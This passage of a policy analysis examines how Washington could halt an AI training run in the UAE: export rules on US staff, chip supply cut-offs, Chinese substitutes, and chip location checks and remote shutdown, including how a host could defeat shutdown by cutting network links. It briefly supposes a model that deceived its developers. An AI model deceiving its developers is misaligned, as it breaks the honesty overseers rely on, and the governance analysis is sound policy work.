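An American manager in Abu Dhabi who rented that much capacity to a Chinese company without a licence could therefore take part in a violation. But neither the guidance nor the new data center control would stop that manager from working on an Emirati or American model. Law firms disagree about whether the November rule also restored a licence requirement for some chips going to the UAE, though that requirement would not cover staff. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says it did, except for transactions among preapproved entities, while BIS's own summary names only five other countries.

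In an emergency, BIS might try to extend section 744.6 to Americans at a cluster in the UAE. Its best legal ground would be biological weapons, because the restriction on supporting them applies worldwide. If the president had learned that the model could design pathogens, officials could tell American staff that continuing the run "could involve" support for a biological weapon. They would have a much weaker case if the concern were that the model had deceived its developers or that the Emirati government planned to keep a copy. The limits of BIS's power are also already in dispute. WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 act authorises all of the November rule, since BIS had backed a bill to expand its powers over remote access and Congress had not passed it.

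A sanctions order under the emergency powers act would be simpler. If the president blocked G42's property, Americans everywhere would have to stop providing services to the company, whatever the model was for. But this would be a drastic step against a partner government, and would affect the American tenants in G42's buildings as well as G42's employees.

### The withdrawal from Chinese chip plants

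BIS has used its power over US persons on a large scale once, against China's chip industry. In its October 2022 rule, it informed all US persons that helping to develop or produce advanced chips at plants in China could support weapons of mass destruction. BIS released the rule on 7 October, and its restrictions on US persons took effect five days later, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

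Companies began withdrawing staff almost at once. KLA and Lam Research, two American makers of chip equipment, had engineers at the main factory of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. The Wall Street Journal reported that by 12 October both companies had stopped servicing machines there, halted installations and begun to pull people out. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The Financial Times reported later that month that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

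The rule also affected Americans who worked for Chinese companies. The Journal found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip firms. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had built careers in the United States before returning to China.

YMTC's plant kept running with the machines it already had, but the company struggled to expand. The Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist in December 2022, and press reports in early 2023 said it was cutting up to a tenth of its staff. State-backed investors then put about $7 billion into the company. In October 2023 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a YMTC memory chip that it called the most advanced of its kind in a consumer product. A few weeks before that, it had found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in a Huawei phone. The 2022 rule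 was meant to keep Chinese plants from using 16-nanometre or more advanced technology.

It is hard to tell how much damage the Americans' departure did, because the same rule also hurt YMTC by cutting off equipment and spare parts. The recovery had several causes. Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled machines, the government paid for domestic replacements, and Japanese and Dutch suppliers kept selling many tools until their own governments tightened export rules in 2023. ASML's instruction applied only to its American staff, so its other engineers could keep visiting Chinese customers.

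BIS softened the restrictions a year after the original rule with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and they now exempt most Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a list of friendly countries. BIS said it did not want to stop them from working for such companies, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The UAE is not on the list, so a similar rule for AI clusters would restrict an American who worked for G42, an Emirati company, but exempt one who worked for OpenAI in the same building.

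The Chinese case shows that American staff will leave within days if a rule threatens them personally and their employers agree. It is weaker evidence of how such a rule would affect an AI cluster. Chip plants depend heavily on the equipment makers' engineers to adjust and repair hundreds of specialised machines, and a finished cluster needs much less of this work. But YMTC's own staff knew how to make its chips, while the people who best understand an American company's training run are likely to be in California.

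### DarkMatter and the limits of later punishment

The UAE has already hired Americans for sensitive technical work that the US government had not authorised. CyberPoint, an American contractor, employed former US intelligence staff on a surveillance programme for the UAE government under a State Department licence. DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company, took over the programme around the beginning of 2016, and some of those staff moved to DarkMatter for higher pay.

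Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke became senior managers at DarkMatter. According to US prosecutors, they worked there between 2016 and 2019 and helped run hacking operations for the Emirati government. Their team used "zero-click" tools, which break into a phone without its owner touching anything. Before they left their previous employer, it had warned them that they could not lawfully provide such services to DarkMatter.

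In September 2021 the three men accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men met its terms. They did not go to prison, but they agreed to pay a total of $1,685,000, gave up any chance of holding a US security clearance again and accepted limits on their future work.

This happened more than five years after they joined DarkMatter and more than two years after Reuters exposed the programme in January 2019. By then the Emirati government had received the services it was paying for. Prosecution did not stop the work while it was under way, though it may have deterred others. Congress later barred some former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving their posts.

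The charges included computer crime and breaches of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and military services. Prosecutors treated hacking for a foreign government as a "defense service". Running a general-purpose AI cluster would not normally count as one, so American engineers at G42 would not face the same charge. Section 744.6, a separate rule, applies only where no other department's licensing rules cover the activity.

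An emergency notice about a training run might deter engineers better than the law deterred the three managers at DarkMatter. The US government would tell the engineers directly, during the run, that continuing was a crime. The managers' former employer had warned them, and they apparently thought the risk was worth taking.

### Which people a training run needs

A large training run needs fewer people than its size suggests. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, during which the job stopped 466 times, roughly once every three hours. Most of the unexpected stops came from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. In 2022, Meta had described training a model called OPT-175B on 992 chips. Hardware failures during that run forced staff to restart the job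 by hand at least 35 times in two months.

At Meta's later rate, a cluster that lost its senior engineers might run for a couple of weeks before a problem arose that the remaining staff on site could not solve, but it could also fail on the first night. Meta's engineers had built the automation themselves and were available when it failed, and a newer or larger cluster may break in ways that nobody has prepared for.

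The hardest people to replace within days are the research engineers who watch whether the model is learning properly. If its error suddenly rises, they must work out whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a mistake in the code, and then decide how far back to restart. A newcomer could read the code but would not know which odd readings the team had already learned to ignore. For an American tenant, most of these engineers probably work in the United States, where they count as US persons regardless of citizenship. The US government therefore has nearly complete power over the people who know the run best. But this power adds little to an order to the company itself, which can tell all its employees to stop.

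Specialists in the cluster's internal network and scheduling software would be the next hardest to replace. Some of them may work for the American operator or for Nvidia, in Abu Dhabi or remotely. Other companies use similar equipment, so a wealthy host could probably recruit substitutes over weeks or months. The technicians who replace failed servers and cables and the people who run the cooling and power systems are easier to find. Few of them are likely to be Americans, although there is no published count of the US persons working at any Gulf cluster.

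If the foreign staff stayed, the run could continue as long as they had administrator access and the automation kept working, though the cluster would slowly lose capacity as parts failed. Section 744.6 would not apply to the American tenant's foreign employees outside the United States, but their employer could order them to stop. They could then resign and join the Emirati owner the next day. The US government could still threaten them under other parts of the EAR, which forbid anyone of any nationality to service chips they know were transferred illegally. Whether a technician in Abu Dhabi would worry about that probably depends on whether he hopes to live or work in the United States.

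A staff ban would do even less to prevent the use of a finished model, because running a model takes a smaller team than developing one and much of the software needed is free to download. The ban might do more to slow the development of the next model, which requires experienced researchers. The best of them could not join a Gulf developer without giving up either American work or American status.

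### How a host could replace Americans

Gulf developers already recruit worldwide. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, built its Falcon models with an international team that included researchers from France. It trained the largest, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Barring Americans from the project would therefore have hindered it much less than ordering Amazon to close the account. However, Falcon 180B was not the most capable model when the institute released it in September 2023, and a complete team that has trained a frontier model is harder to hire.

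The host country can also help American staff change their citizenship. The UAE offers ten-year residence visas to skilled foreigners and since 2021 has been willing to give citizenship to selected scientists and professionals. An American who accepts an Emirati passport is still bound by section 744.6 unless they also renounce US citizenship before a consular officer. That would take too long to help anyone in a sudden crisis, but a government expecting trouble could arrange it in advance. The New York Times reported in 2023 that G42's Peng Xiao, who had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary, had given up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule appeared, and by 2025 his company listed him as Chinese.

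Pressure on Americans already in the UAE would work faster. They may have homes, savings and children at school there, and the UAE could refuse to let them leave. In 2018 it detained Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, for more than six months and sentenced him to life in prison for spying before pardoning him. An American engineer who received a notice from BIS might have to choose between prosecution at home and trouble in the UAE. Even if the UAE kept her there, she could claim not to understand a problem with the training run. Other foreigners would notice, and the UAE depends on attracting them. Companies faced similar questions about their employees when governments took over oil fields.

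AI systems may eventually make controls on American staff much less effective. AI agents already write and debug software at the leading developers, and they could take over some of the work of the engineers who watch a training run. An American company that provides the agent as a service can close the account, but a notice to US persons will not remove a copy already running on machines in Abu Dhabi. The company's most capable model may also be at the site, and a host that could use its weights would have some of the expertise lost when the engineers left. However, developers still keep human engineers on call for failures that their software cannot handle, and a model could ruin the run if nobody checked its repairs.

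## Cutting off chip supply and how long it takes to matter

Operators who ran a cluster without American engineers would still depend on American suppliers for chips, spare parts, repairs, software updates and technical advice. Washington could stop most of these at once by putting the cluster's owner on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, because suppliers would then need a licence for almost everything they send. The effect on a cluster in Abu Dhabi would depend on how soon each supply ran out.

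### What a working cluster uses up

A well-stocked site could probably run for months without deliveries, although the Gulf operators have not published what they keep. AI chips fail often enough that operators stock spares. In Nvidia's recent design, 72 chips work together in one rack, with four on each removable tray. When a chip fails, a technician usually swaps the whole tray for a spare and sends the faulty one back to the manufacturer. Operators also stock cables, power supplies, network switches and coolant pumps.

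Losing software updates would matter less in the short run. Drivers, the programs that let other software use a chip, and firmware, the code stored on the hardware itself, keep working if the manufacturer stops updating them. Engineers often avoid changing them during a training run because a new version can introduce faults. The loss would become a problem over a year or more, as security holes stayed open and new AI software began to require newer drivers.

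How long a cluster could run without technical support is hardest to estimate. Nvidia and the server makers help with faults that operators cannot explain, such as a chip that produces wrong results without reporting an error. Such a fault might occur on the first day or not for months.

| Supply | What it contributes | How long a cluster runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Growth, and replacement of old chips with faster ones | Indefinitely, at its present size |
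| Spare parts | Replacement of failed trays, cables, power supplies and pumps | Months on existing stock, then it slowly shrinks. Less if one critical part runs out |
| Repairs | A return flow of mended trays into the stock of spares | About as long as the spares last |
| Driver and firmware updates | Bug fixes, security patches, support for new software | A year or more |
| Technical support | Diagnosis of rare faults | Until a fault appears that local staff cannot solve |

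The durations are estimates, because there is no public case of a large AI cluster losing all of these at once. Civil aviation offers a rough comparison. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical support in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Within months Aeroflot was taking parts from some jets to keep others flying, and airlines were buying parts through third countries. Russian carriers flew about 95 million passengers that year, down from 111 million in 2021, partly because foreign airspace was closed to them. By 2024 the number was close to its 2021 level. A data center should tolerate missing parts better than an airline does, because a failed chip doesn't put anyone in danger.

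### How fast a cluster declines

If a share *f* of a cluster's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, a share (1 − *f*)^*t* still works after *t* years. At a failure rate of 5%, a cluster of 35,000 chips loses 1,750 in the first year, about five a day.

Meta's account of its Llama 3 training run offers a check on the 5% figure. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to faults in the chips' memory. If each of these 220 faults had ruined a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9%. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a restart clears some faults. But a bad batch of chips could push it much higher. Titan, a US government supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia processors, needed three rounds of rework on those processors in about seven years.

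Losses could also exceed the number of dead chips. If one dead chip puts a whole four-chip tray out of use, only 0.95^4, or about 81%, of trays would still work after a year at a 5% annual failure rate. Technicians could recover most of the difference by moving good chips between broken trays, but on the newest boards this is specialist work that a local workshop might not manage.

Cutting off chip supply would have little effect on a training run already in progress. Over 90 days, a cluster would lose a little more than 1% of its chips at an annual failure rate of 5%, and a little more than 2% at 9%, so the run would finish perhaps a day or two late.

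The cluster's standing against its competitors declines much faster. If leading developers multiply their compute by *g* each year, a cluster that receives no new chips keeps (1 − *f*)/*g* of its share of the frontier each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the most capable models was growing four- to fivefold a year. That growth reflects longer training runs as well as larger clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, found that the performance of the leading clusters had doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth may have changed since, so the table gives both rates.

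| Annual failure rate | Chips working after a year | Share of the frontier kept if it grows 2.5 times | Share kept if it grows 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 38% | 19% |
| 9% | 91% | 36% | 18% |

Almost all of the decline in a cluster's share comes from other people's growth. Even a cluster that never lost a chip would fall to between 20% and 40% of its former share in a year, and one with a 5% failure rate would fall to between 4% and 14% in two years. Cutting off new chips is therefore a powerful way to prevent growth, and cutting off spare parts as well adds very little. Neither would end the run that worries the president, unless the chips had a built-in way to be switched off from abroad.

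A falling share is also only a relative loss, because the cluster can still do everything it could before, and better methods let it do more. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, a host that kept up with published research could next year train a model as good as today's best with about a third of the compute. If the president fears that another country will overtake the United States, a cut-off begins to help within a year or two. But it doesn't prevent the misuse of a model of today's strength, because the frozen cluster is still large enough to train one.

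Construction adds a further delay. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100 MW data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average, according to an estimate published in Just Security. Operators install chips near the end of that period, so refusing a shipment now would leave a nearly finished hall empty but would not stop the halls already running. Sites damaged in the war can take months to recover. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE, hit in March, were still offline in July. Iranian strikes have also disrupted the ports through which spare parts arrive, so parts may be delayed even if Washington approves them.

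### The rules in December 2026

Until July 2026, the EAR put the UAE in two groups of countries of concern to the US government over chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. A rule that took effect on 10 July moved it to Country Group A:5, alongside long-standing American allies in Europe and Asia. The change made many military and industrial goods easier for the UAE to buy, but BIS wrote a narrower arrangement for AI chips.

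The rule, published in the Federal Register, keeps a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of recipients. The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. It also names G42 and Core42, until April 2027, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Nvidia can ship to them without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.

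Unlisted buyers must still apply for a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of approval. MGX, an unlisted Abu Dhabi investment company, has a separate promise that BIS will look favourably on its applications. BIS had kept a licence requirement for unlisted buyers in the UAE all along, which settles most of the disagreement among law firms over whether the November rule restored one.

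Saudi Arabia and Qatar have specific approvals instead of an exemption. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for Humain and G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

The larger Qatar deal, for 300,000 chips, runs through 2028 and sets conditions on physical and remote access and on customer checks. The Wall Street Journal described the sites that will receive 200,000 of the chips as American-owned, but the Commerce Department (2026) says only that they are "operated by U.S. companies". An American company could operate machines in a building that a Qatari company owns, which would make the arrangement in Qatar more like the one in Abu Dhabi.

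| Recipient | What it may receive | What Washington decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Eight American companies in the UAE | Chips without a licence, no end date | Nothing, unless BIS changes the rule |
| UAE government agencies | Chips without a licence, no end date | Nothing, unless BIS changes the rule |
| G42 and Core42 | Chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 | Whether to extend the approval |
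| Other buyers in the UAE | Chips under licence, with a presumption of approval | Each application |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips | Any further approval |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | Each authorisation under the deal, and compliance |
| American-operated sites in Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 | Each authorisation under the deal, and compliance |

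The November 2026 rule on renting compute to companies from China and other restricted countries, now section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to all of these arrangements. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s but only a few hundred Blackwell chips, which is less than 1% of G42's first allotment.

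A data center cannot easily stay below the threshold by splitting up its business. BIS adds together sites that share work over a network, and it counts capacity that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company. If a data center will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation.

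The rule also covers chips already in place, because BIS treats a switch to restricted customers as a new transfer. The control includes associated software and technology (National Law Review, 2026), so a supplier might also need a licence to send some updates to a data center serving those customers. Data centers that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions".

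That penalty itself threatens supply. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data center that applies in time and does not get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A foreign operator that went to court would certainly cite that advice.

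BIS could stop further shipments under a licence by revoking it, but the revocation alone would not require the owner to switch off chips that had already arrived lawfully.

### Whether licence-free sales give up leverage

Just Security's contributors believe the July rule gave away much of America's bargaining power, and they found no new Emirati security commitments in return. They say control over compute may be one of the country's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years.

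Lawyers who have read the rule closely consider it less generous than press reports suggested. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) stresses that the rule widens licence exceptions but does not abolish licensing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that only approved entities can receive chips freely. Both firms are right about the text, but the approved entities include the main builders of large clusters in the UAE. The remaining licence requirement mostly covers smaller buyers, whom BIS expects to approve anyway.

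A better defence of the rule is that Washington can reverse it quickly. BIS could issue it without public comment and put it into effect the same day because the 2018 export control act exempts BIS from the usual procedures. It could take G42 off the list in the same way. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, and the November rule has since closed one of the gaps that worried Just Security. Licence-free buyers may not rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, because being on the list does not override section 744.24.

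Generous supply may even increase leverage. A country that receives no chips has nothing to lose from a cutoff and a strong reason to look for another supplier. One that builds its power plants, data centers and software around regular American deliveries would lose a lot if they stopped. David Sacks's argument that the world should run on American technology depends on this reliance.

Cutting off supply gives leverage only over chips that have not yet shipped. The July rule and the April expiry date are almost nine months apart. If G42 imported chips over that period at the rate of 100,000 a year it once sought, it would receive about 75,000, roughly twice its licensed allotment. It probably could not use that many at once, but a few thousand spares would cover years of failures in a cluster of 35,000. Under licensing, officials could slow deliveries by taking their time over licences, as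 they did for months in 2025. To slow deliveries now, they would have to act openly against a partner. If they restored the licence requirement for everyone, they would also affect eight of the largest American companies.

Under the July rule, Washington can still stop growth, but it has lost information about who is buying, a quiet way to delay deliveries, and some control over how many chips will already be in the Gulf when a dispute begins.

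### Fear of losing the next shipment

Supporters of using chip supply as leverage can reply that a cutoff need not take effect quickly. If a host government knows that defying Washington would end its deliveries, it may never obstruct an American company. The threat works when the host's expected loss, *pV*, is greater than *B*, its benefit from defiance. Here *V* is the value to the host of future American chips, and *p* is the chance that Washington would stop deliveries and keep them stopped.

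There is some evidence that Gulf governments make concessions for chips. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that G42 promised to divest from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft's investment, and that Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department reportedly held back its approval of chip sales in 2025 until the UAE began to honour its promises to invest in the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes that approval as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

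But the Gulf states gave up little in these concessions, and they made them over months while they were waiting for something they badly wanted. By contrast, a host that seized a model might gain something it could not buy at any price, so *B* could be very large. And if officials copied the weights in secret, Washington might never learn that it had a reason to stop the deliveries.

The host would also have reasons to think *p* was low. Cutting off the UAE would strand the American companies that rent capacity there and deprive Nvidia of a large customer. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. Emirati officials might reasonably wonder whether this president would punish them for long.

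Washington's recent dealings with China could encourage the same doubt. *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, an article on the games website Attack of the Fanboy summarising reporting by The New York Times and The Washington Post, describes documents that a House committee released in November 2026. According to the documents, by May the department had approved the sale of more than 800,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, some of which were on a Pentagon list of firms with military ties. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. A Gulf government that saw the United States relax its strictest chip controls for its main rival could expect to wait out a cut-off.

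The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to make its threats more specific. In its November rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in their export control status, and that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List. But these penalties concern evasion by Chinese customers. BIS has published no comparable warning to host countries that interfere with an American company's cluster, and adding one would be an easy way to raise *p*. The Gulf states also rely on American military protection, which gives Washington a separate and perhaps stronger threat.

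On the available evidence, fear of a cut-off probably discourages slow, visible misbehaviour, such as buying Chinese equipment or renting chips to the wrong customers. It offers much less protection in a crisis over something the host country values more than several years of chip deliveries.

### Whether Chinese chips could fill the gap

A host would worry less about losing American chips if China could replace them. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, makes Ascend chips that do the same kind of work as Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported the following month that Huawei had offered Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers only small numbers of an older model.

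Huawei has been expanding since then. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C has a little less than a third of the processing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so matching the 350,000 or so Blackwells in a 1 GW cluster would take about 1.1 million 910Cs, nearly twice the planned output for the year. Huawei's systems also use more than twice as much electricity for the same work, though this would matter less to a Gulf state than to most buyers.

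China's own demand for chips leaves it few to export. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had received requests to send more than 3.4 million American chips to Chinese buyers, according to the same documents about sales to China. The number probably overstates real demand, because reporters found empty offices at two of the companies that the House committee has questioned. Some buyers may also prefer American chips. Still, Chinese companies would be unlikely to have requested so many if domestic factories could meet their needs.

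Switching suppliers also takes time. Engineers would have to adapt their training software, which is usually written for Nvidia's chips, and find new faults. A host could move a checkpoint to Huawei machines, but it could not add those machines to an existing Nvidia cluster and continue the same run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei has trained large models on its own hardware, so these problems can be overcome.

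Switching to Huawei's chips would also carry legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A Gulf company that had already lost access to American chips might ignore the warning, but it would have to be more careful if it still hoped to regain access or did business in the United States.

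For the next few years, then, China could replace only a small part of what a Gulf host would lose, and the host's frontier training would fall behind. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one. DeepSeek reportedly still planned to run its models on Huawei's chips. A few thousand of these chips, about as many as Huawei was offering abroad in 2025, could serve a government's own needs. A host that had obtained an American company's weights could therefore keep running the model on Chinese hardware even if every Nvidia chip in the country stopped working.

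## Location checks and remote shutdown built into AI chips

Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its chips have no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The lack of a remote shutdown matters most at a cluster that G42 or Humain runs for itself, where no American company has an account it could use to cancel a job.

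Researchers have proposed building the missing control into the chip itself, so that it would work no matter who owned the data center. Location verification would tell US officials roughly where a chip is. Remote disablement would stop or slow the chip, either on a signal or when a periodic permission expired. Congress and Nvidia have made far more progress on location verification, but only remote disablement could help the president with the run in Abu Dhabi.

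### How a chip can show where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret number, called a private key. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip uses its key to compute and return a signature, a short code that nobody without the key could produce for that number. The server then checks that the signature is genuine. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

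No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes a time *RTT* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *RTT* / 2

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the chip's answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 400 km away. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

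The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it is hard to make a distant chip look close. Radio links could do so, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. A cautious inspector would therefore treat a 4-millisecond response as a limit of 600 km rather than 400 km.

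A 400 km circle around a landmark server in Abu Dhabi includes Doha and part of southern Iran. An answer within 2 milliseconds would shrink the circle to 200 km, which excludes the Iranian mainland. Western China is about 2,500 km away, and an answer from there by fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. The method is therefore well suited to its main purpose of catching chips that a buyer in a permitted country has passed on to China.

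Combining distance limits from several servers can narrow the area further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach but considers converting delay into distance technically difficult, and concludes that such network measurements are insufficient on their own.

Researchers have quickly become more optimistic about locating chips by response time. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the location of AI hardware as an open research question. A year later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged tracking by response time highly feasible within two to four years, though fairly imprecise. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think roughly one year would be enough, and note that researchers have already made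 a rudimentary version work on Nvidia's H100 chips. They also cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, small sums compared with the price of the chips.

### What a location check leaves out

A correct answer shows that a device with the chip's key is within the calculated distance, but not who is using the chip or what it is computing. Avellar and Grunewald treat these as separate problems with weaker solutions. To check how a chip is used, they suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, though they rate this method's effectiveness as low. They also suggest auditing how much capacity a cloud company gives each customer.

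In the president's case, if Emirati soldiers took over the building and kept the run going, the chips would pass every location check because they would still be in the same racks. They might also pass if the soldiers moved them to another site in the UAE, since most of the country is within 400 km of Abu Dhabi. The landmark server would have to be in the UAE or a neighbouring country, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark can falsify its measurements. A server inside the US embassy would be safer than one in a commercial data center.

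If the host country cut the outside network connection, the chips would stop responding to location checks. US officials would learn that something had changed, but an accident could have the same effect.

The check does improve on David Sacks's method of visiting a data center to count the server racks. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, had conspired to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the scheme involved putting non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, where the real machines should have been. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector counting racks would have found nothing missing, but a replica cannot sign an answer. However, a real chip cannot respond either while it is in a crate or a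 warehouse, so the method would miss a theft in transit until the chip failed to appear at its destination.

### Two ways to stop a chip from abroad

In the simplest design for remote disablement, someone with the right key, perhaps at Nvidia or BIS, signs a stop command and sends it to the chip over the network. The chip's firmware checks the signature and stops the computation. This could take minutes, but it works only if the command reaches the chip. A host that cut the outside network connection first would protect the run from shutdown, just as it would block a command from the tenant's own engineers.

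The other design uses a permission that expires after a fixed period, say 30 days. The chip then stops computing until it receives a new permission signed by the licensing authority. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND called their version "offline licensing", and Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would need an up-to-date operating licence. The permission can instead cover an amount of computation, so that the chip does not need a clock that its holder cannot reset.

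A host that cuts the site's connection blocks both stop signals and renewals of the chips' permission to run. A permission that needs renewal therefore still works against a host that isolates the site, while a stop signal works only if the host leaves the connection open.

| Design | If the line stays open | If the host cuts the line | Would it halt the run in Abu Dhabi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Washington learns roughly where the chips are | The answers stop and the chips keep working | No |
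| Stop signal | The chips stop within minutes | The signal never arrives and the chips keep working | Yes, if it arrives before the host cuts the line |
| Expiring permission | The chips stop when the authority refuses the next renewal | The chips stop when the current permission runs out | Yes, but only once the permission expires |

How soon a run would stop depends on how long the permission lasts. If it lasts *T* days and the host breaks off contact at a random moment, the chips work for another *T*/2 days on average. A host that planned ahead would wait for a renewal and get nearly all of *T*. With 30-day permissions, that host could finish a run with three weeks left. With 24-hour permissions, the run would stop within a day, which may still be too late for a president who wants it stopped that night. A licensing authority could combine short permissions with a stop signal, so that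 a host that broke off contact could delay the shutdown by at most a day.

If an authority refused to renew a cluster's permissions, the chips might not all stop at once. If the renewal dates were spread evenly over 30 days, a third of the chips would stop in the first ten days, and engineers could keep restarting the job on the remaining chips at a slower pace. The authority could stop the whole cluster at once only if all the permissions expired together.

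If permissions expire quickly, a broken cable or a fault at the licensing authority could also shut down honest customers' chips. Connections to the Gulf sometimes fail. In September 2025, damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic in the region. A permission is a small file, so an operator could fetch it by satellite during a cable break. A fault at the authority would be harder to get around, and customers would reasonably want compensation if it happened.

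Either design would leave the checkpoints intact, so the host could resume the run on unlocked chips if it had enough of them and could decrypt the weights.

Remote disablement is attractive mainly because it would work on clusters where Washington has little other control. An order to Nvidia to stop renewing permissions would affect Humain's own machines as much as those that OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi, and neither government would have to send anyone to the site. But an order covering a whole campus would also stop work that Washington wanted to continue. Nvidia could select chips by their individual keys, but it would need a current record of which customer was using each chip.

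Some researchers want AI chips to enforce much more detailed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one such idea, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor would accompany each chip and apply whatever rules governments had agreed on. A strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because officials could govern the chip remotely wherever it was.

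### What Nvidia's software does now

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that can help to locate chips. Customers install a program on their servers, and it reports temperature, power use, errors and utilisation to an online service. The software cannot stop a training run because, according to a post by Nvidia, it can only read information from the chips and cannot change how they work.

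The software also checks whether a chip is genuine. According to a technical introduction by Nvidia, the chip signs a record of its firmware and settings, and an Nvidia service compares this record with the expected values. The checks run daily or on demand, and they work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on older models such as the H100.

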